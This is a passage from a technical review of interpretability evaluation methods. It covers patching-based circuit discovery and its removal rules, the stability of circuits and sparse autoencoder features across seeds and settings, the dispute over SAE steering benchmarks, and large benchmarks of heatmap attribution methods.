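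On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda tested which of the circuit's 13 main heads each version of patching detected. With probability as the score, noise and swapping each detected six, but not the same six. Noise detected both of the heads that work against the correct answer, while swapping detected only one. The swap had already lowered the average probability of the correct name to 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03 more. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the drop of about 0.027 needed to count as detected. The logit difference has no lower limit at zero, and it detected both heads. Pixel flipping has the same problem as probability when the classifier's output is already close to zero.

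Noise has a different weakness, because the model was never trained on such inputs. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the correct name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. With swapped names, their attention pattern stayed the same except that the names were exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible and using the logit difference.

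They also recommend corrupting different words in turn. Changing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the first mentions of both names revealed all three with almost every version of patching.

### Rescoring published circuits

The original evaluation of the IOI circuit replaced whole heads with averages at specific positions, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of heads, the scores rose substantially. Replacing activity at every position lowered the scores. Resampling instead of averaging also lowered them, but this drop was statistically significant only for heads. The published circuit consists of edges at specific positions, so the closest test replaces edges at those positions. With averages, this test gave a median score well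 above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can look faithful on average and still fail on many prompts.

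The ratio needs the score with nothing kept because that score depends on what replaces the removed parts. In Miller and colleagues' study of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing the whole model's activity with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the replacement introduced a wrong answer. A raw accuracy of 33% would therefore mean no recovery with averages but some recovery with resampling.

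Their clearest case is a tiny transformer that a program compiled, so every step of its algorithm is known. For each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Resampling leaves this edge's activity unchanged, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the correct circuit under that rule omits the edge. Replacing the activity with zeros destroys the position information, and the correct circuit then has to include the edge.

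An earlier benchmark scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero version of the circuit, although all three used or approximated resampling. None recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling version, which all three recovered perfectly. The earlier low scores had come largely from the mismatch between the two removal rules.

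### How much the circuits themselves vary

Patching every edge separately takes too many runs on a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the change in the edge's activity by the gradient of the score. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages that gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted versions of the input. Both are solvers whose target quantity is the exact patching effect.

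Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, where the model must complete a year with a later one. For each task, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

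| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets it. That circuit had a single edge under nearly every setting they tried, and perfect agreement about one edge is weak evidence that the procedure is stable.

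Changing the settings had larger effects. On Greater-Than in the Instruct model, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in the replacement activity and in how they combined scores across prompts gave a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28 ≈ 0.36. When only the replacement activity changed, the circuits had 28 and 16 edges, and the larger did contain all of the smaller, which gave an index of 16/28 ≈ 0.571. Comparing circuits of equal size would help separate disagreement about which edges matter from disagreement about how many to include.

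The edges retained in these circuits may have had almost no effect. On IOI in the same model, five different circuits with 3 to 12 edges, all found with activity from a corrupted prompt, each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Using averages instead changed this to 72% or 82%. The error therefore seems to depend on the replacement and hardly at all on the circuit. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. If it also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, the low overlap would show only that the methods disagree about circuits that don't work.

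The circuits in GPT-2 small look less arbitrary. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 Greater-Than circuits found under many combinations of settings. Four of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, which suggests that the circuits share a small, stable core while their other edges vary.

### A benchmark with one removal rule

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare circuit-finding methods. It pairs each test prompt with a fixed second prompt, whose activations replace those outside the circuit. It scores circuits by the faithfulness ratio f, computed with the logit difference. It measures f at ten size limits, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plots f against size. CPR is the area under this curve (higher is better), and CMD is the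 area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

For one small model trained to implement a known circuit, the benchmark also reports AUROC, the chance that a method rates an edge in the circuit above one outside it. The CMD and CPR columns below are averages over 11 task-model combinations, calculated from the published results.

| Method | CMD | CPR | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.068 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
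| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.095 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.075 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average activity | 0.191 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Random circuits | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG best on average. On CPR, it beats plain EAP in all 11 comparisons. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead depends on a single combination of task and model, IOI in Qwen-2.5. Without that combination, plain EAP averages 0.068 and EAP-IG 0.073. On the benchmark's private test set, however, EAP-IG keeps its CMD lead without that combination.

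Exact patching did not always give the best results either. On IOI it had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each edge's effect separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. A solver that is more accurate for single edges can therefore produce a worse circuit.

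Using ten sizes avoids an arbitrary size limit but requires choosing how to weight the sizes. Both areas use a linear horizontal axis for the share of edges, so half the axis covers circuits that contain more than half of the model's edges. Circuits with under 1% of the edges, the ones a person could hope to understand, cover only 1% of the axis. A logarithmic axis would give small circuits far more weight and might change the ranking.

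The benchmark varies the removal rule when methods search for circuits, but it scores every circuit by replacing the removed parts with activity from the partner prompt. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected averages to do worse. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on replacing anything, EAP did better with averages (0.78) than with partner prompts (0.73). This is one small model, but the result suggests that the large gap in the other columns comes at least partly from using the same replacement in the search and the test.

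*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. These entries were scored by the same kind of area under the faithfulness curve, so they don't settle whether the benchmark's ranking holds under other removal rules.

### Rankings of circuits under three removal rules

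Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, changed the removal rule used for scoring, although they ranked circuits and not the methods that find them. They made many variants of published circuits by swapping some of the components or edges for others, keeping the size the same. They gave each variant a faithfulness score based on how close its output distribution came to the full model's. To judge that score, they measured how well each variant reproduced the behaviour on new prompts, always with resampling. The table shows how often the variant with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

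| Task | Resampling | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their scores with zeros was no better than chance. The yardstick uses resampling, so the last two columns, for averages and zeros, partly measure how much those rules disagree with resampling rather than how often they are wrong. The first column, for resampling, doesn't have this problem and shows fewer errors. Resampling erred more often on circuits found by four automatic methods, preferring the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

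Models with known circuits give better evidence against a replacement rule. In one such model, replacing the removed parts with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons that involved the known circuit, compared with 1.1% for resampling and 0% for averages. The circuits that were wrongly ranked higher with zeros reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuits.

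### Different causal questions

Miller and colleagues defend the use of different removal rules because the rule partly defines the task. In their view, replacing the removed parts with zeros suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while averages over IOI prompts suit those who take that mechanism for granted and study how the model picks the right name. The choice of partner prompt narrows the question further. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name, which is different from producing the correct name at all.

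This defence works for the choice between zeros, averages and resampling, provided the replacement leaves the rest of the model working normally. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that noise often doesn't meet this condition. The defence doesn't cover choices that leave the causal question unchanged. For example, the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of prompts that Miller and colleagues used to compute the averages. That number is like a solver setting, as is the number of background rows for Shapley values, so researchers should increase it until the score stops changing. The gap between EAP's estimate and the exact patching effect is also approximation error.

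Other choices follow from how the circuit is defined. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by its edges needs a test that replaces edges, and one defined at specific positions needs a test at those positions.

A paper that relies on the defence has to state its causal question in words, for example "given that a name comes next, which edges determine which of the two names it is?" It also has to report the activity that replaces the removed parts, the prompts that supplied this activity, the score, the order of averaging, and whether the search for the circuit used the same removal rule as the test. If the paper doesn't report whether the removal rules match, readers can't tell whether a method finds poor circuits or finds good circuits for a different question.

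## Sparse autoencoders: sparsity, encoders, seeds and baselines

A single attention head in a circuit may take part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for smaller units. An SAE approximates the activity at one point in a language model, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for a single concept that people can understand.

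### The loss and the choices in it

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. For activity x, an encoder computes the strength of every feature, and a decoder adds up the directions:

h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The columns of W_d are the directions, each of length 1. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in h)

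The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. L0 is the number of features with a non-zero strength, and it is between 20 and 200 in most published SAEs.

The penalty weight λ doesn't fix L0, just as the weight on mask size in Meaningful Perturbation doesn't fix the size of the mask. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If the activity consists of one direction with strength a, the best estimated strength h minimises (a − h)² + λh, which gives h = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero.

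Other designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and drops the rest. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU keeps a strength unchanged if it passes a threshold learned for that feature. These rules, like the rule that strengths can't be negative, are constraints because they change which sum counts as the best description.

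The solver consists of gradient descent, which finds the dictionary, and the encoder, which finds the strengths for each input in a single pass. The outcome of gradient descent can depend on the seed and the length of training. An iterative sparse-coding algorithm could replace the encoder, using the same dictionary but solving a new optimisation problem for every input.

Dictionary width acts more like a constraint. A small dictionary may have one feature for mammals while a large one has separate features for pigs and dogs, and neither result is a numerical error.

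### One pass or many steps

A one-pass encoder can fail even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Only one direction is active at a time, at any strength.

The encoder's output for C is a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. It has to equal the true strength whenever C is active, which forces the constant to be zero. It also has to be zero whenever A or B is active, so the weighted sum can't be positive for either. But C is 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B, so the sum can't be positive for C either, and no choice of weights works.

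Matching pursuit gets this case right. It picks the direction that overlaps most with the activity, subtracts the activity's component along that direction, and repeats on what is left. For the activity (0.6, 0.8), the overlaps with A, B and C are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The algorithm picks C, which leaves nothing, and stops.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a more general result for dictionaries with more directions than the activity has numbers. If two or more directions can be active at once, no encoder of this form recovers all the strengths correctly, even where theory guarantees that recovery is possible. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that it is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well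 enough, to return an optimal answer for every input.

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 directions, three of them active at a time, combined into activity vectors of eight numbers. They gave every encoder the true dictionary, so any differences came from the solver. A small network with a hidden layer recovered the directions' strengths nearly 10% better than the standard encoder, measured by correlation. An iterative solver that started from the standard encoder's answer did best. They didn't use matching pursuit, and they note that their results may therefore understate what iterative solvers can do.

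They also trained three methods on the activations of GPT-2 small. They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe a feature from examples and another use the description to predict which new examples would activate it.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Features never active | Median interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
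| Iterative | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The network with a hidden layer beats the one-pass encoder on both error and L0. The iterative method can't be ranked against either, because it has a higher error but uses far fewer features. Its L0 also depends on a cut-off, because none of its feature strengths were exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below 0.00001.

Each method also learned its own dictionary here, so the differences no longer reflect solver error alone. The differences in interpretability are statistically significant, but the test covers 500 features from what appears to be one training run per method, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with a new seed.

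### Why one sparsity level is not enough

Ranking the iterative method would require several versions of each method, trained at different sparsity levels. Plotting quality against L0 then gives a curve for each method. A common measure of quality is loss recovered, which replaces the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

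H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with zeros in place of the activity. It has the same form as the faithfulness ratio for circuits. Here are invented results for two designs:

| L0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Design B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The curves cross between L0 = 50 and L0 = 100, so a comparison at only L0 = 50 would favor design A, and one at only L0 = 100 would favor design B.

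Using the same λ for both designs doesn't make the comparison fair, because they can still end up with different numbers of active features. If that λ gives A an L0 of 50 and B an L0 of 100, B scores 0.93 and A scores 0.88. At an L0 of 50, B would score only 0.85.

Even a whole curve measures only reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly. It could do this by giving every input its own direction, which would explain nothing.

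### Does better reconstruction help with other tasks?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, each on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, two small language models. They used seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

Besides loss recovered and automated interpretability, they computed six scores. Sparse probing tests whether a few features can predict a labelled concept, such as a profession. Absorption measures how often a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate because a narrower feature activates instead. RAVEL tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language spoken there. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that confuses profession with gender and checks whether deleting a few features removes the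 confusion. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact. The last score measures how well an SAE can remove knowledge of biology from a model without other damage.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of the other scores. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best and the original ReLU design worst. Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight scores at L0 values between 40 and 200. The ReLU design had the best results for single-feature probing, at an L0 above 200.

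The rankings also depended on sparsity and dictionary size. With 100 to 500 active features, most designs reconstructed about equally well, and above 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead on the other scores. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design, but they lowered SCR for most designs and generally raised it for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's SCR advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model may represent the tested concepts too weakly.

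They recommend comparing designs across L0 values from 20 to 200. That range would include the crossing in the invented example but not the ReLU design's best probing results.

### How large a difference is reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark, which he had helped to write. He scored one SAE five times, changing only the test's random seed. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated that two single scores must differ by at least about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

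| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 deletions, another SAE would have to score above 0.177, nearly twice the score of the SAE it is compared with, before we could conclude from a single run that it was better.

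SCR and TPP have a more serious problem. With 500 deletions, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR also fell with 10 deletions for two of the four SAEs in that experiment. On synthetic data with known features, SCR with many deletions was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality.

This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka. The method's lead on SCR and TPP now deserves little weight, although Karvonen and colleagues mainly report SCR with 20 deletions, where the problem may be smaller. Its lead on RAVEL is more credible because RAVEL's disentanglement score is highly repeatable. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric.

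He also trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On nine other scores, a different variant won with each seed. This would happen 37.5% of the time (¾ × ½) if the four variants were equally good. Still, a paper with one training run per variant could report a winner on any of these scores when the difference was only noise.

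### Which features return with a new seed

Two training runs can also reach similar scores with different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Each had about 33,000 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

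SAE features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

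Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE, for example, had a feature for definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its automatic description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short joining words. A list of features from a single run is therefore an incomplete inventory of what the model represents.

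The overlap between seeds depends on other settings. Wider dictionaries and more active features lowered it, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, although TopK reconstructs better than the ReLU design when L0 is low. These effects help explain why earlier studies were more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, the earlier studies found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design.

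Two SAEs can have low overlap even when their features span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions and, using those directions as axes, another learns (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is ⅔, so by the 0.7 rule the SAEs share no features.

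Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this across several models, layers, widths and designs. Individually, the features that didn't recur had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but together they reflected low-dimensional spaces that did recur. Most of the useful signal was in the stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still concludes, from experiments on the amount of training data, that similar behaviour doesn't prove that features are similar.

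The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on its claim. Average reconstruction may barely change between runs, so fewer seeds may be enough to compare it. Showing that one design finds a concept and another misses it takes several runs of each, because the concept may have its own feature in one run and not in the next.

### The steering dispute

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text so that a chosen concept appears in the output. With an SAE, researchers usually add one feature's direction, multiplied by a steering factor, to the activations. If the factor is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

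In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

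They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text, scored by AUROC (here, the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it).

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

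LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small number of added parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activity without the concept from the average with it.

Every steering method had the same budget for tuning its steering factor. For each concept, it could try 14 factors on five instructions and was then scored on five others. Prompting had no factor to tune and used one prompt per concept, so a larger tuning budget can't explain its lead.

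The comparison was less even in how each method chose its feature. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 learned a direction from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the basic SAE entry relied on an automatic description being correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the SAE's low scores. They also used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, but this improved only detection.

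Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer the explanation that some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, others mainly promote it in the output, and few do both. To compute a feature's output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt and measured how strongly the model then favoured the words that the feature's direction points to. They dropped features with low scores and repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B.

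| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter accounts for only part of the nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report. The rerun alone accounts for about 75% of the total gain at layer 31 (0.247 of 0.330) and about 29% at layer 20. The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

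They suggest that the rerun scored higher because it used different instructions or because language-model judges are unstable. The order of averaging is another likely cause. AxBench appears to take the harmonic mean for each response and then average, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over the responses first. Averaging the ratings first can raise the score but never lower it. For example, suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both harmonic means are 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

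This matters because Arad and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from AxBench instead of rerunning those methods. At layer 31, the filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 by 0.07, but the rerun had already raised the unfiltered SAE's score by 0.25, and ReFT-r1 might have gained as much. At layer 20, they report that the SAE reaches 90.7% of the score of the best method that works on the model's activations. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, which lowers the figure to 87%.

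The filter also makes the averages cover different concepts, because a concept whose feature fails is dropped from the SAE's average but kept in those of the other methods. Benchmarks of counterfactuals have the same problem when they leave out failed searches. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of random features. The best SAE scores in the table come from a stricter threshold, 0.1, so they may rest on a minority of the concepts. Scoring every method on the concepts that pass the filter would show whether these are easier to steer.

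AxBench therefore supports only the conclusion that SAE features picked by automatic description or by detection steer these two models worse than the best alternatives. Arad and colleagues show that changing only which feature is used has a large effect. Together, the two papers don't establish that SAEs match supervised methods.

Later work confirms that features need individual treatment. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting features only by their statistical scores is not the best choice for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) find that some features need much more steering than others for the same effect, and that the directions around a feature partly predict how much. Testing too narrow a range of steering factors could therefore make a usable feature look useless.

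Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to concepts using the output score and tagged posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Their SAEs came close to AxBench's result for LoRA. Wu and colleagues describe choosing AxBench's steering factor separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one factor for all features. The two studies differ in the amount of tuning, since Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses per feature (20 factors on 20 instructions) and AxBench generated 140. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best pairs of features and labels, so the problem of missing concepts remains. Unlike Arad and colleagues, they reran the prompting baseline, and it still beat their SAEs.

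## What published benchmarks vary and what they leave fixed

The steering studies are hard to compare partly because they held different choices fixed. Every benchmark has to fix some, and the large benchmarks show which choices researchers usually think are worth varying.

### What surveys of the field count

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new explanation method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22. This sample is small, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and the survey's percentages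 are approximate.

The share of papers that repeat a comparison with another solver, constraint or parameter would be more useful here, but the survey's main findings don't include it, and such a count may not exist. The closest figure comes from a questionnaire in the same paper, in which 9 of 34 researchers and practitioners named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty in using explanation methods.

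Other surveys count studies with people, but their counts don't cover settings either. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with a human evaluation at 0.7%, far below 11%. It covers a much wider literature, and its search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss user studies mentioned only in the main text. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 41 quantitative, 10 qualitative and 31 mixed medical user studies.

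### Four large comparisons

Four benchmarks of heatmap methods give more detail. The broadest is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024). *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested whether results carry over between datasets. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) comes from *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024). *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS) by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measured how much heatmaps change when the image changes.

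| Choice | LATEC | Gevaert and colleagues | IDSDS | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods | 17 | 14 | 23, including variants | 4 |
| Datasets | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Models | 3 per kind of data | 1 per dataset | At least 10 | 4 |
| Scores | 20 | 13 | 1 | 3 and their average |
| Method parameters and solvers | Fixed, with a check on 3 methods | Fixed | Some variants entered as separate methods | Fixed |
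| Constraint on the sign of heatmap values | Positive values only | Not varied | Raw and absolute values | Not varied |
| Removal rule | One per score | Three | Zeros, with a check on others | Not needed |
| Other test settings | Fixed | Fixed | 16 or 64 patches | Five image changes, one strength each |
| Random seeds | Not varied | Repeated runs of two scores | Training seeds checked | Not varied |

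All four vary the explanation methods, and most vary the data and models widely. They vary the settings of those methods least.

### LATEC and its rankings

LATEC covers ordinary images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds, which are 3D shapes stored as sets of points. It has 11 scores for faithfulness, six for robustness to small input changes and three for complexity. Together with the datasets, networks and explanation methods, these make 7,560 combinations. The combinations do not vary the settings of any explanation method or score.

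Klein and colleagues turn the scores into rankings in five steps:

1. Score 50 inputs for each combination and rescale the results.
2. Take the median of the 50.
3. Average these medians over all datasets and networks for one kind of data.
4. Rank the methods on each score.
5. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the scores for one criterion, such as faithfulness.

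Using ranks keeps a score with a wide numerical range from dominating the average. The standard deviation of the ranks shows how much a method's position varies across scores. On images, DeepLIFT and LRP Attention both have a mean faithfulness rank of 7.5. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and LRP Attention combines LRP with a transformer's attention weights. The standard deviation is 3.4 for DeepLIFT but 6.0 for LRP Attention, which ranks first on three scores and 16th or 17th on three others.

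Klein and colleagues measured how often the scores disagree by testing whether a method's ranks varied less across scores than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, the test detected this in only 44% of cases on average, and never for the sliding patch method. With 11 scores, the test can easily miss real agreement, so the other 56% of cases don't prove that the ranking was random. The disagreement is still large, since for a ResNet-50 the standard deviation of a method's faithfulness ranks averages 3.35 places, compared with about 4 for ranks drawn at random from 14 places.

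The three complexity scores agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues trust them less. These scores treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region, even though a person would probably find the compact region easier to read.

Some of the published ranks look like errors. On medical volumes, three of the faithfulness scores produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, which mostly follows the order in which the table lists them. Tied or missing scores could produce this pattern. Without these three scores, DeepLIFT would move from fifth to first, and LRP Attention would fall from second to ninth.

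Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline inputs, as a first choice because it is consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. It ranks second for faithfulness and first for robustness on images, and fourth and second on volumes. On point clouds it ranks only eighth of 14 for both.

### Ten samples for LIME

Klein and colleagues chose the methods' parameters by eye, using five examples per dataset. They consider this the most realistic approach, and it avoids tuning a method on the scores later used to evaluate it. But they gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation. On images, each method had to estimate weights for about 200 regions from those samples, and they came last and second-last for faithfulness. Pihlgren and Främling's experiment suggests that LIME needs far more than ten samples.

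The low sample count may not be the whole explanation. LIME ranked first for faithfulness on point clouds with the same ten samples, although Klein and colleagues used a different type of regression there. Still, their advice against using LIME and Kernel SHAP on high-dimensional data is poorly supported without a test that uses more samples.

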